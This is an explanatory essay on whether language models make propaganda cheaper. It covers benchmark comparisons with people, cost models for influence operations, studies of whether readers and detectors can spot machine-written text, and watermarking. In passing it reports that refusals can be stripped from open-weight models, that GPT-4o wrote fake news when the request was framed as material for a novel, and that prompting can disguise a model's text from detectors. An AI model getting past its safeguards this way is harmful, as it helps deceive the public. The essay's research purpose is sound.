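Brown and colleagues ran such a check on GPT-3. They concluded that contamination had a minimal effect on most of their datasets but might have inflated the scores on a few, whose results they either left out of the paper or marked with an asterisk. They searched for each of the three-digit addition problems in two forms, one with a plus sign and one with the word "plus", and found very few matches.

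A search like this catches only the wordings that somebody thought to look for, so it would miss a sum inside a word problem or a table. Missed wordings matter more for a riddle or a legal question, because a paraphrase on a discussion forum can give away the whole answer. Test makers now often write new questions and keep most of them private. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote new questions and published only about a fifth of them.

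Even a test with no leaked questions can favor either models or people. The bar exam is closed-book for people, but Martínez argues that GPT-4 in effect takes it open-book, because its parameters store so much of its training text. Martínez adds that the multiple-choice questions, on which GPT-4 did best, are unlike a lawyer's daily work. Exam scores are useful for people because those who can answer the questions can usually also do related things that the exam leaves out, such as interviewing a client, but a model that answers them may not have those abilities.

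Tests can also be unfair to the model. Brown and colleagues asked GPT-3 to restore words spelled backwards, such as "stcejbo" for "objects". A child can do this, but GPT-3 got fewer than 1% right, even with 100 examples. Because GPT-3 processes text as tokens rather than letter by letter, its failure revealed little about how well it could handle language.

### Where models stand in late 2026

In mathematics, the right comparison for models is now with the best mathematicians. Kelly and colleagues list Alpöge's 2026 proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis among the recent advances of language models. The proof is written in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. The generalised hypothesis includes the original, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Kelly and colleagues also list OpenAI's AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations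 of fluid flow, and a computer has checked that work too. Mathematicians had been trying to settle both problems for generations, so comparing models with the average person no longer shows much about their mathematical ability.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, compares models with professionals at office work. People with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. An average task takes a professional seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the model's work with the human original without being told which was which, and spent over an hour on each comparison. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons.

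The scores rose quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, reports combined win and tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score somewhat above 50%. But GPT-5.5 was better than the professionals on these tasks, since an equally good model would score 84.9% only if about 70% of the comparisons were ties, which is hard to believe of work that takes seven hours.

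The figures are less exact than they look because the graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. The graders could also sometimes guess which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

A more important limit is that every task came with complete instructions and allowed only one attempt. In an ordinary job, people spend much of their effort working out what the task is, and Patwardhan and colleagues report that models did worse when given less context. GPT-5.5 therefore exceeded professionals at clearly specified tasks, which does not show that it could replace them.

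OpenAI's next two flagship announcements included no new score against professionals. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in July, includes results from a version of the test that only ranks models against one another, using Elo ratings. GPT-5.6 Sol was about 254 points ahead of GPT-5.5, which on the usual chess scale means winning about four times in five. The September announcement of GPT-6 Astra had no GDPval result, as EconoTimes (2026) points out. The figure of 84.9% probably understates what the newest models can do.

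OpenAI instead highlighted the model's result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 abstract puzzle environments in which a player has to work out the rules by experimenting. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard software and 99.9% with software that let it carry its reasoning over from one request to the next and compress long conversations. The two runs also used different reasoning settings. In the second run, it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. The second set-up is arguably the fairer comparison, because people can remember what they were just thinking without special software.

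Some tests are still hard for every model. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) collects difficult tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and the best model scored 12%. That score alone doesn't show whether people are better, because a specialist in one of those fields might score 90% in it and nearly zero in the others.

High scores do not reliably lead to greater use, either. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI's economists of 19 kinds of business department. Departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval tended to increase their use of the top models faster, but the correlation was only 0.34, which accounts for about 12% of the variation and could easily be chance with only 19 departments.

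### Right once or right every time

A model that beats professionals on average may still get simple things wrong. Kelly and colleagues designed their exam to measure how often this happens. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with one original and three close variants.

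The five best of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. Given four tries, each of them solved something in every family. But when a family was counted only if the model was right on repeated tries and on all the variants, the average fell to 85.8%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes the best result, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakest of the 18 models had an 80-point gap between what it got right at least once and what it got right every time.

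Much of this drop comes from the same arithmetic that turned gradual improvement into sudden jumps. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time ($0.97^4$). An error rate that is easy to overlook in a single score therefore matters in a job that requires thousands of correct answers.

However, the exam concentrates on known weaknesses rather than fairly sampling easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong in four tries. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved reading images. Extra reasoning also helped much less with images than with text. Someone who uses a model only to write will seldom run into most of these failures.

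People are not perfectly reliable. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 70 people answered everyday reasoning questions, and each later repeated the ones they had got wrong. Their first and second answers were only moderately consistent. A person who answers a question correctly today may therefore miss it tomorrow, so if a model has to be right every time, the people it is compared with should be held to the same standard.

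How much reliability matters depends on the use. A hospital that lets a model summarise patients' records needs every summary to be right, but a propagandist can ask for ten versions of an article and publish only the best. A score for consistency therefore understates the danger of propaganda, which depends on the best article a model can write in a few attempts.

### Good prose and persuasive prose

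Writing was a weak point for GPT-4. Martínez notes that OpenAI reported scores between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on a school exam in English literature and at about the 54th on the writing section of the GRE, a test for graduate school admission. GPT-4's percentile was no higher than GPT-3.5's on either test.

Models have improved a lot since then. The 84.9% is an average over all 44 occupations in GDPval, not a score for journalism, but the occupations include editors and journalists, and a model could hardly reach that average with clumsy prose. Models can now easily match the clear, correct and well-organised writing of an average person. Matching the writers a propagandist would otherwise hire is harder, but still much easier than matching the experienced professionals in GDPval.

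Neither comparison shows whether a model is as persuasive as a person. An editor may prefer an article for its accuracy, structure and style even if it changes no reader's opinion, while a clumsy post that appeals to its readers' suspicions might change more minds. To measure persuasion, researchers need to compare the opinions of people who read a model's message, people who read a human writer's message, and people who read neither. The choice of human writer also matters, because a model that is more persuasive than volunteers from an online survey may not be more persuasive than a professional campaigner.

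## The argument that general-purpose models make false content cheap

A propagandist does not need a model that writes better than a professional campaigner. One that writes well enough for much less money would do, and researchers have worried about this since 2019. Set out in full, their argument has five premises:

1. A user can get a general-purpose model to write false content with a prompt alone.
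2. Readers cannot reliably recognise that content, either as machine-written or as false.
3. The content persuades some of the people who read it.
4. It costs much less than content written by people.
5. A cheaper supply of false content changes what people believe or do.

If all five hold, language models are dangerous even if nobody builds one for propaganda, because the general ability to write includes the ability to write convincing lies.

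Three of the premises concern whether readers can recognise false text, whether it changes their minds, and whether more of it would change what a whole population believes. Only research on readers and voters can answer those questions. What a prompt can produce, and at what price, depends on models and budgets.

The argument depends less on whether readers can recognize machine-written text than on the premises about prompts and cost. An article can persuade someone who knows that a machine wrote it. But if false content still required a specially trained model, or cost as much as a human writer, propagandists would have little reason to change what they already do.

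### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but declined to release it. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) listed the malicious uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts, and spam and phishing. It argued that such technology was lowering the cost of fake content and disinformation campaigns, but gave no figures. GPT-2 was erratic. About half of its samples on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable, but it could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

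OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters straight away, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. It called this a staged release, meant to let it study how people used each version before it published a stronger one. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports what OpenAI learned in those nine months. OpenAI's staff watched forums with a history of spreading disinformation and saw some talk of misusing GPT-2, apparently prompted by press coverage, from people with little technical skill. They found no clear misuse there. It was still difficult to get consistently convincing text without much human oversight.

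This is weak evidence that the fear was misplaced. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that state-backed groups do not discuss their plans on public forums, and the full model was not yet available. The episode did show that a developer gains little time by withholding a model. Within the nine months, two groups of students had reproduced GPT-2, and one had published its version.

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes Grover, a fake-news generator that a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence built to study it. The team trained Grover on 120 gigabytes of news articles. Given a website, a date and a headline, Grover could write the article, then invent an author and improve the headline.

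Zellers and colleagues asked online workers to rate, on a scale from 1 to 3, how much articles read as if they came from a trustworthy source. Articles from known propaganda sites averaged 2.19, and Grover's versions of them averaged 2.42. On ordinary news, Grover's articles were rated lower than journalists' articles. The question was mainly about style, so the scores do not show that anyone believed the articles. Grover could also distinguish its own articles from human ones with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detectors. The researchers therefore argued for releasing such models.

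Training the largest version of Grover cost $25,000, and collecting the articles cost another $10,000. A government could easily afford that, but it would also have needed people who knew how to train a language model, and the model could write only news. Grover is therefore better evidence for the premise about cost than for the premise about prompts.

A year later, GPT-3 removed the need for special training, since a prompt with three news stories and a headline was enough to get a believable article. Brown and colleagues warned that the model could make up for the shortage of capable human writers that limits many kinds of misuse, but they did not think the danger was immediate. The threat analysts they consulted had seen no change in state-backed operations since GPT-2. The analysts doubted that language models were worth a large investment, because nobody had convincingly shown that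 the models beat existing ways of producing text, and methods for controlling their output were at an early stage. Brown and colleagues also described a social media bot that produces coherent text 99% of the time. A person still has to catch the other 1%, which limits how far the operation can grow.

According to the same paper, the energy needed to generate 100 pages of text costs a few cents. So text was already almost free to produce in 2020, and the main remaining expense was paying someone to check it.

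### Six tasks for GPT-3

OpenAI gave early access to GPT-3 to researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who tried to produce disinformation with it. CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021) reports the results on six tasks that are common in such campaigns:

| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Varied short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human involvement |
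| Elaboration | A medium-length story from a short prompt, such as a headline | Good, and consistent after fine-tuning |
| Manipulation | An existing news article, rewritten to support a different view | Reasonably good with little oversight, in a small test |
| Seeding | A new story that could start a conspiracy theory | A close imitation of the style of QAnon, an American conspiracy theory; effect on followers unknown |
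| Wedging | Messages that set particular groups against others or prompt them to act | Credible within minutes when a person helped, but with stereotypes and racist language |
| Persuasion | Messages to change people's views, some tailored to their politics | Changed some survey answers when a person chose the messages |

One persuasion test was about the withdrawal of American troops from Afghanistan, and the other was about sanctions on China. After people read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and the researchers had selected, the share opposed to the sanctions doubled. A doubling could be a rise from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%, so the size of the change depends on the starting share. The survey also doesn't test whether people believe machine-written lies, because an argument against sanctions can be made without false claims.

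GPT-3 had trouble writing long texts. According to ZME Science's *AIs can already produce convincing propaganda and disinformation*, the researchers left articles out of the survey because the ones GPT-3 wrote were too poor. Readers in the news test could hardly tell GPT-3's articles from human ones, but an article can look human and still stray from its subject. CSET lists a lack of focus among the model's faults, and this does much more harm to an article meant to persuade than to one that only has to pass as human.

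The best results came when a person wrote the prompt, chose among the model's outputs and edited them. In Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), the researchers describe a future campaign in which a few senior managers instruct a machine and select its best work "instead of overseeing teams of human content creators". They did not think any existing system could fully replace the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that had hundreds of people working to influence the 2016 American election. Ben Buchanan, one of the researchers, saw volume as a further advantage, because operators could try many versions of a message and keep the ones that worked.

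The Next Web (2021) objected that GPT-3 was useful only for heavily curated, tweet-sized text, and that a person could make up plausible nonsense more cheaply. The first point is a fair summary of much of what CSET found, but nobody had yet calculated the costs to test the second.

CSET's results generally support the premise that a prompt is enough, at least for short messages. Only the medium-length stories needed fine-tuning to be consistent.

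The main obstacle today is that post-trained models refuse some requests, which works best when the request is plainly malicious. A request for a post against sanctions can look the same whether it comes from an angry exporter or a foreign intelligence service, so a developer that refused every such request would be refusing ordinary political speech. Propagandists can also download an open-weight model and fine-tune it to remove its refusals. Refusals therefore make the work somewhat harder and more expensive, but they do not make the premise false.

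### Musser's cost model

By 2023 a larger group of researchers from Georgetown, OpenAI and Stanford had studied influence operations. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) called its assessment "inherently speculative". Josh Goldstein, a co-author, told VentureBeat that the tools would probably reduce the cost of content and the number of people needed to produce it. Neither statement includes an estimate of the saving.

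Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, tried to put a number on it. Musser compares two ways of producing short social media posts. In one, people write every post. In the other, a model writes drafts and a person reads each one, edits it lightly if necessary, and accepts or rejects it. The second way is cheaper when

$$\frac{1}{p}\left(\frac{w}{\alpha L} + c\right) < \frac{w}{L}$$

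The hourly wage is $w$ and a person can write $L$ posts in an hour, so a human-written post costs $w/L$. A person can produce and check drafts $\alpha$ times as fast as they could write posts. Each draft costs $c$ in model fees. Only a fraction $p$ of the drafts are usable, so dividing by $p$ accounts for the discarded ones.

Since $c$ is tiny, the condition is roughly $\alpha > 1/p$. If one draft in four is usable, the model saves money as long as checking a draft is more than four times as fast as writing a post.

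Musser had to estimate the inputs from indirect sources because propagandists do not publish their accounts. He took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour from job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations, or about 44 cents a post on average. A 40-token draft cost between 0.06 and 2.4 cents. Musser assumed that checking a draft is 2 to 10 times as fast as writing one, a range taken from studies of programmers who accept or reject code suggested by AI. This input affects the break-even point most, but it is also the weakest, because deciding whether a tweet is usable is not much like deciding whether code is.

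Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from these ranges. On average, using a model began to save money when about 25% of its drafts were usable, with a range of 12% to 51%. With 75% usable, it cut the cost of a post by more than two-thirds. Over a campaign of 10 million posts, that would save about $3 million, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

Three million dollars is a small sum for a government, and few governments are known to have run campaigns that large. In Twitter's published records of state-linked campaigns between 2018 and 2021, only Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey exceeded 10 million posts. The proportional saving would matter more to a private firm that sells disinformation and keeps whatever it doesn't spend.

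By the same cost model, a general-purpose system suits a propagandist better than a specially built one. Training a model on the scale of GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million. Compared with an existing open model that was fine-tuned for $600 and produced usable posts 85% of the time, a custom model would pay for itself only after about 410 million posts, even if every post it wrote were usable, so an operation of ordinary size has no financial reason to build a specialized model like Grover.

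Developers can watch for misuse of the models they host and ban the accounts responsible. Musser estimates that each ban would take up between half an hour and two hours of a propagandist's worker's time. If human writers were the only alternative, a developer would have to catch about 4% of a model's outputs to make it not worth using, assuming the model is usable 75% of the time. But if an open-weight model is 90% as good, a propagandist can switch to it, and monitoring then adds less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million posts.

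### A simple case

The arithmetic is easier to follow with round numbers. Suppose a writer earns $20 an hour and produces 10 posts an hour. Each post costs $2. A reviewer on the same wage checks 60 drafts an hour, and half of them are usable. That gives 30 posts an hour at about $0.67 each, a saving of two-thirds. If the share of usable drafts changes, the cost changes with it:

| Share of drafts that are usable | Usable posts an hour | Cost of each |
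|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 10 | $2.00 |
| 1 in 4 | 15 | $1.33 |
| 1 in 2 | 30 | $0.67 |
| 3 in 4 | 45 | $0.44 |
| All | 60 | $0.33 |

If only one draft in six is usable, a reviewer who reads 60 drafts in an hour finds 10 posts. A writer would have written as many in the same hour, so using the model saves no time.

The table leaves out the price of the model. At one cent per draft, 60 drafts add 60 cents to the $20 hourly cost. If half the drafts are usable, that adds about two cents per post.

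### What better and cheaper models change

Lower model prices make little difference as long as a person reads every draft. In Musser's figures, labour is nearly nine-tenths of the cost of the combined method, so making the model free would lower the average break-even point only from about 25% to about 20%. Prices were also already low in June 2023, when GPT-3.5 cost a thirtieth as much per token as GPT-4, and models small enough to run on a laptop now write better than GPT-3.5 did.

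(Reasoning models can push the other way, because their working uses tokens too. Two thousand tokens of working before a 40-token post would have cost 12 cents at GPT-4's 2023 price, more than the average cost of having a person check the draft. A tweet hardly needs that much thought, though.)

The quality of a model's output affects the cost of a post more than the model's price does. A model that can match experienced professionals at office work, as GPT-5.5 did in GDPval, should produce a usable short post nearly every time it complies with the request. In the simple case, this puts the propagandist in the bottom row of the table, where a post costs 33 cents.

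To get below 33 cents a post, the propagandist has to publish some drafts unread. If the reviewer still checks 60 drafts an hour, but these are only a tenth of the total, the operation produces about 600 posts an hour at a labour cost of just over three cents each. The price of the model then starts to matter, because a charge of one cent a draft is almost a quarter of the total cost.

The risk is that mistakes get through. At an error rate of 1%, an operation on this scale publishes five or six bad posts an hour. Musser mentions networks of Twitter accounts that in 2023 posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, revealing that a machine was writing their posts. How much such mistakes matter depends on the campaign's aim. Musser notes that a campaign meant only to drown out a topic can tolerate a few absurd posts. But operators who have spent a year passing off an account as a retired nurse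 in Ohio might lose the account because of one mistake.

Better models have probably reduced the cost of long texts more than that of tweets. GPT-3's articles were too poor for CSET's survey, but a current model can write a competent one. If a writer earning $20 an hour needs three hours for an article, it costs $60. If a reviewer at the same wage can read a draft in ten minutes and half the drafts are usable, the reviewer's time costs less than $7 per usable article. The model would save money even if only one draft in ten were usable.

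A language model saves more work in producing false content than in producing reliable news, because a propagandist can skip most of the fact-checking. A newspaper that uses a model still has to check the names, figures and quotations in each draft, which can take longer than writing the article.

### Accounts, audiences and trust

Writing may never have been the main expense of an influence operation. In CSET's *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists*, a shorter account of the cost model, Musser acknowledges reports that these operations are already extremely cheap, which has led some researchers to call the threat overhyped. An operation also needs accounts to publish its posts, followers for those accounts, and some way to earn the followers' trust. Musser's model covers only the writing, and Musser says that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more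 than producing the content.

The Internet Research Agency's budget gives a rough upper limit on how much money a language model could save a propaganda operation. Press reports put the agency's 2014 budget at $10 million, about half of which seems to have gone on wages for some 600 staff. Even if all of them had been writers, and a model had saved 70% of their wages, the total budget would have fallen by only 35%. Many of them presumably did other work, so the real saving would have been smaller.

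CSET recommended that social media platforms go after the fake accounts that spread the messages rather than try to work out who, or what, had written them. If fake accounts are the scarce resource, cheaper text does not give a propagandist much more reach.

Besides saving money, a model can help keep an operation secret. A large staff of writers is hard to hide. In 2022 a reporter from the Russian news site *Fontanka* applied for a job at Cyber Front Z, a pro-Kremlin operation, got an offer, and published the pay and the quota of 200 comments a shift. Writers short of time also paste the same text into many accounts, and those working in a foreign language make odd mistakes. Investigators use both as clues. A model can word every post differently in fluent English, which makes each account last longer and so lowers a cost that Musser left out.

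The newer reply to the objection is that models now do more than write. As agents, they can use a browser and other software to do much of the work of running a fake account, such as filling in a profile, posting about everyday matters, answering comments and remembering what the account said last month. An agent can do this work for the price of the tokens it uses.

Suppose that writing makes up 20% of a campaign's budget and running the accounts 50%. A model that cuts the cost of writing by 70% reduces the total by 14%. If agents also cut the cost of running the accounts by 70%, the total falls by 49%. These shares are invented, and Musser's model doesn't include agents, but the example shows that the objection depends on people still being needed to run the accounts.

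Agents help less with building audiences and trust. Platforms can require a phone number or proof of identity, and they can look for groups of accounts that behave alike, however well written their posts are. Gaining followers also takes time, and although an agent can run a thousand accounts in the meantime, it cannot make people follow them.

Propagandists may not use language models even if doing so would save them money. Musser recalls predictions in the 2010s that Russia would release a wave of deepfakes, which are convincing fake videos and images, but deepfakes remained a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology existed. A state agency whose budget depends on the size of its staff may even prefer to keep its writers. Private firms have more reason to switch, and governments paid them at least $60 million for influence operations between January 2019 and November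 2020.

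## Whether readers can recognise machine-written text and the false claims in it

The argument's second premise is that readers cannot reliably recognise false content from a language model, either as machine-written or as false. These abilities are separate, since a reader can know that "vaccines contain tracking chips" is false without knowing whether a person or a program wrote it. A reader can also be sure that a chatbot wrote a notice about polling hours and still believe the wrong closing time in it. Researchers also ask how credible a text seems, which differs from whether it is true because readers may find a true story implausible. Most of the experiments measure only whether people can tell if a person or a program wrote a text.

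### The GPT-3 news experiment

Brown and colleagues asked readers only about authorship. They took the titles and subtitles of 25 articles from the news site newser.com and put each pair after the three real news stories in their few-shot prompt. Models of eight sizes then wrote a roughly 200-word article for each title. A program selected and formatted the outputs, so nobody could pick the best ones.

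For each model, about 80 people in the United States took a quiz in which every title came with either the original article or the model's version. They chose among five answers, from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, excluding "I don't know", and guessing would give 50%. To check that people were paying attention, the researchers gave another group articles from a deliberately bad model, which had no context in its prompt and chose its words more randomly.

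| Size of the model (parameters) | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deliberately bad control (160 million) | 86% |
| 125 million | 76% |
| 350 million | 61% |
| 760 million | 68% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% |
| 13 billion | 55% |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 52% |

Readers' accuracy fell gradually and unevenly as the models grew. Readers were more accurate with the 760-million-parameter model than with one half its size, perhaps because each model had its own group of readers and only 25 articles, so a few unusual articles could shift the average. Between 13 and 175 billion parameters, accuracy fell by only three points, although the models' three-digit addition improved sharply over the same range. These averages don't show a threshold at which articles suddenly start to pass as human.

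The result for GPT-3 also held for longer texts. With 12 world news stories from Reuters and machine versions of about 500 words, readers again scored 52%, against 88% for the bad control. Accuracy varied widely between articles: readers were right only 12% of the time about GPT-3's story on a split in the United Methodist Church, but 61% of the time about the easiest article, on the actor Joaquin Phoenix's tuxedo.

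GPT-3 had only a headline and subtitle for each event, so it had to make up the details. Nobody asked the readers whether they believed those details, and the 52% figure does not measure belief.

### Believable in spite of the errors

In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) measured the credibility of text generated by GPT-2 models with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. In their first experiment, the models continued a *New York Times* story about a North Korean cargo ship from its first sentence or two. The researchers threw out continuations with obvious mistakes and kept the most convincing, as a propagandist would. This did not remove every mistake. In one of the selected stories, printed in the appendix, an ambassador talks about "legitimate game-show celebrations".

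In a later experiment, people no longer selected the stories. The researchers generated 300 with each model and used a simple program to remove advertisements and unfinished last sentences. About 200 people per model each read and rated a different story. They rated stories from the middle model, which has 774 million parameters, far more credible than the smallest model's, but rated the largest model's no more credible than the middle one's. The difference between the two smaller models is sharper than any change in the GPT-3 table. In that table, readers were better at recognising text from the larger of two models of nearly the same sizes as these. Three models are too few to show whether credibility jumped or climbed steeply and then levelled off.

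Solaiman and colleagues describe participants in this research who noticed inaccuracies or missing sources, explained them away, and rated the story by how plausible it seemed. Readers can evidently notice an error without rejecting the story. Kreps and colleagues also found that people's party affected which stories they found credible, and that reading a story did little to change their views on policy.

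### True and false tweets

In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) tested separately whether readers could recognise false claims and machine-written text. They collected 220 tweets on 11 subjects, including vaccines and autism, climate change and the flat Earth. Half were by Twitter users and half by GPT-3, and half of each group were false. The 697 participants judged whether each tweet they saw was true and whether a person had written it.

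| Tweet | Right about who wrote it | Right about whether it was true |
|---|---|---|
| True, by a person | 67% | 72% |
| True, by GPT-3 | 34% | 84% |
| False, by a person | 60% | 92% |
| False, by GPT-3 | 40% | 89% |

Averaged over true and false tweets, participants judged 63% of the human tweets and 63% of GPT-3's to be written by humans, so they could not tell the two apart. They still recognised 89% of GPT-3's false tweets as false.

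GPT-3's false tweets fooled people slightly more often than false tweets written by humans (11% of the time against 8%). That difference would add up over millions of posts, but it is smaller than the difference for true tweets, where readers rejected 28% of those written by people and only 16% of those written by GPT-3. Readers' high scores on false tweets may overstate how well people recognise misinformation in general, because the falsehoods were famous and many of the participants had degrees. Most people have heard for years that the Earth is not flat, but they would have no such background knowledge to help them judge an invented story about a local hospital.

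Recognition is worse with news. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, collected 2,438 judgements from 504 people on short news texts, many of them written by seven models, none newer than GPT-4o. Participants correctly judged the truth of 75% of the false machine-written texts and 66% of the true ones, but recognised only 59% and 45% as machine-written. Their accuracy at spotting fake news also fell from 71% over the first ten texts to 61% over the third ten. Fatigue might explain the drop, but so might a change in the group, since some participants left before reaching thirty texts.

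Loth, Kappes and Pahl's *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), another paper from the same web platform, concludes that people cannot tell machine-written text from human-written text. About 98% of its texts were machine-written, which leaves very few human ones for comparison. The correlation between how much people know about fake news and how well they judge authorship is 0.35 in *Can Humans Tell?* but below 0.12 in the other paper.

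Local knowledge can even make readers worse at recognising false news. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025), South Africans were better than other readers at recognising true news about their country but worse at recognising false stories written by GPT-4o, apparently because they trusted the news more in general. GPT-4o had refused direct requests for fake news but produced it when the researchers asked for material for a novel.

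### Readers who write with chatbots

Most people are still about as bad at spotting machine-written text as they were in 2020. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged short self-descriptions and were right 50% to 52% of the time. It also reports that training people raised their accuracy on GPT-3's writing to only about 55%. In *TURING* (2026), 214 people judged texts in ten genres and got about 59% right.

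Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and concluded that people do not reliably beat chance at recognising AI-generated content. Of the 24 results for text, only two were clearly above 50%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of judges, and some studies had very few. For example, two poetry critics both identified the machine's poem, but with two judges the 95% interval runs from 34% to 100%, so the result doesn't count as clearly above chance. The same is true of two people who assess applications to a physical therapy course, who recognised machine-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy.

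Practice with chatbots seems to matter much more than training. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to read magazine and newspaper articles, half of them written by a model given the titles and subtitles of the human articles. Four of the readers seldom or never wrote with chatbots. They labelled 57% of the machine-written articles as machine-written, but also 52% of the human ones, and were very confident in their answers. The other five, who frequently used chatbots for writing, correctly identified 93% of the machine-written articles and mislabelled about 4% of the human ones.

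The majority vote of those five readers was wrong on one of the 300 articles. It stayed accurate on text from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-pro, despite attempts to disguise the text. The practised readers noticed words that models often use, such as "crucial" and "vibrant", as well as tidy structures and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that journalists keep writing "says" where models use synonyms. The inexperienced readers took any fancy word as a sign of a machine and good grammar as a sign of a person, although good grammar is more typical of machines.

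Five people are a small sample, and one of them caught only 17% of o1-pro's articles and none of the disguised ones. But others have the skill too. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026), 19 annotators averaged 87.6% accuracy across nine languages. Since GPT-3, then, some readers have become good at recognising machine-written text. It is uncertain whether they could recognise text from the models of late 2026, since o1-pro dates from 2024. Jeff Hancock, who studies deception at Stanford, told Stanford HAI that developers could also tune a model to fit readers' assumptions about human writing, so that it "comes across as more human than human".

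These experiments also overstate how often anyone would notice a machine in ordinary life, because the participants know they are looking for one. In one small study in Ramos's review, 21 women chatted with a partner who might be a person or a program. When the researchers warned them of this beforehand, 85% of their judgements were right, compared with 52% without the warning.

### Statistical detectors

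Software can look for patterns that readers miss. The simplest detectors run a text through a language model and measure how predictable each token is, much as perplexity does. People make unlikely word choices more often than models do, so a text with very few of them is probably machine-written. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT are refined versions of this idea. Trained detectors, such as the commercial product Pangram, learn the difference from large numbers of human and machine texts.

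The predictability method is easy to defeat. In tests by Russell and colleagues, Binoculars detected 93% of Claude's articles but only 7% of o1-pro's when o1-pro was prompted to disguise its style. Pangram detected 90% of the disguised articles, and a version built for such cases detected 97%.

Detectors have since become very good, and a general-purpose model can now recognise machine-written text from a zero-shot prompt. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared models and detectors on more than 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the detector Pangram each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. On a smaller sample, accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

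The rate of false accusations matters most when machine-written text is rare. Suppose that a platform checks a million articles, of which 1% are by a machine, and that its detector catches 97% of those, or 9,700:

| Human articles wrongly flagged | False accusations | Share of all flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,900 | 51% |
| 0.5% | 4,950 | 34% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 1% |

The bottom row is roughly what Desai and colleagues measured on their benchmarks. Gemini flagged 0.5% of 812 news articles as machine-written. The articles were newer than the model and Pangram considered them human-written, though a machine may have written some of the flagged ones.

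Older detectors were much less accurate, and many people still use weak ones. OpenAI claimed 95% accuracy for the detector it released with GPT-2, but *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that later tests found much lower accuracy and that OpenAI withdrew its newer detectors. In a 2024 survey, two-thirds of American teachers said they used AI detectors regularly.

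For propaganda, length is a bigger problem. The documents in the new benchmark averaged 751 words, and a tweet has perhaps thirty, which gives any detector little to work with. Mixed authorship is harder too. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, which is what happens when a propagandist asks for an article around a chosen lie, Fable 5.2 recognised the prose as a machine's 81% of the time. (That category includes human texts in which a model changed only a few words, so an article that a model wrote from scratch is probably easier to catch.)

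Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not show which texts contain false claims. Pangram flagged 770 of 1,559 recent peer reviews from scientific journals as machine-written, but this does not mean that half of the reviewers were spreading disinformation. As more honest people write with chatbots, machine authorship becomes weaker evidence about whether a text is true.

### How a word-choice watermark works

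A developer can make detection easier by hiding a signal in the text as the model writes it. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text does this by slightly changing how the program picks each token. A simplified version has four steps:

1. A secret key, combined with the last few tokens, gives every possible next token a score of 0 or 1. Without the key, the scores look like coin tosses.
2. The program draws two candidates for the next token, using the model's ordinary probabilities.
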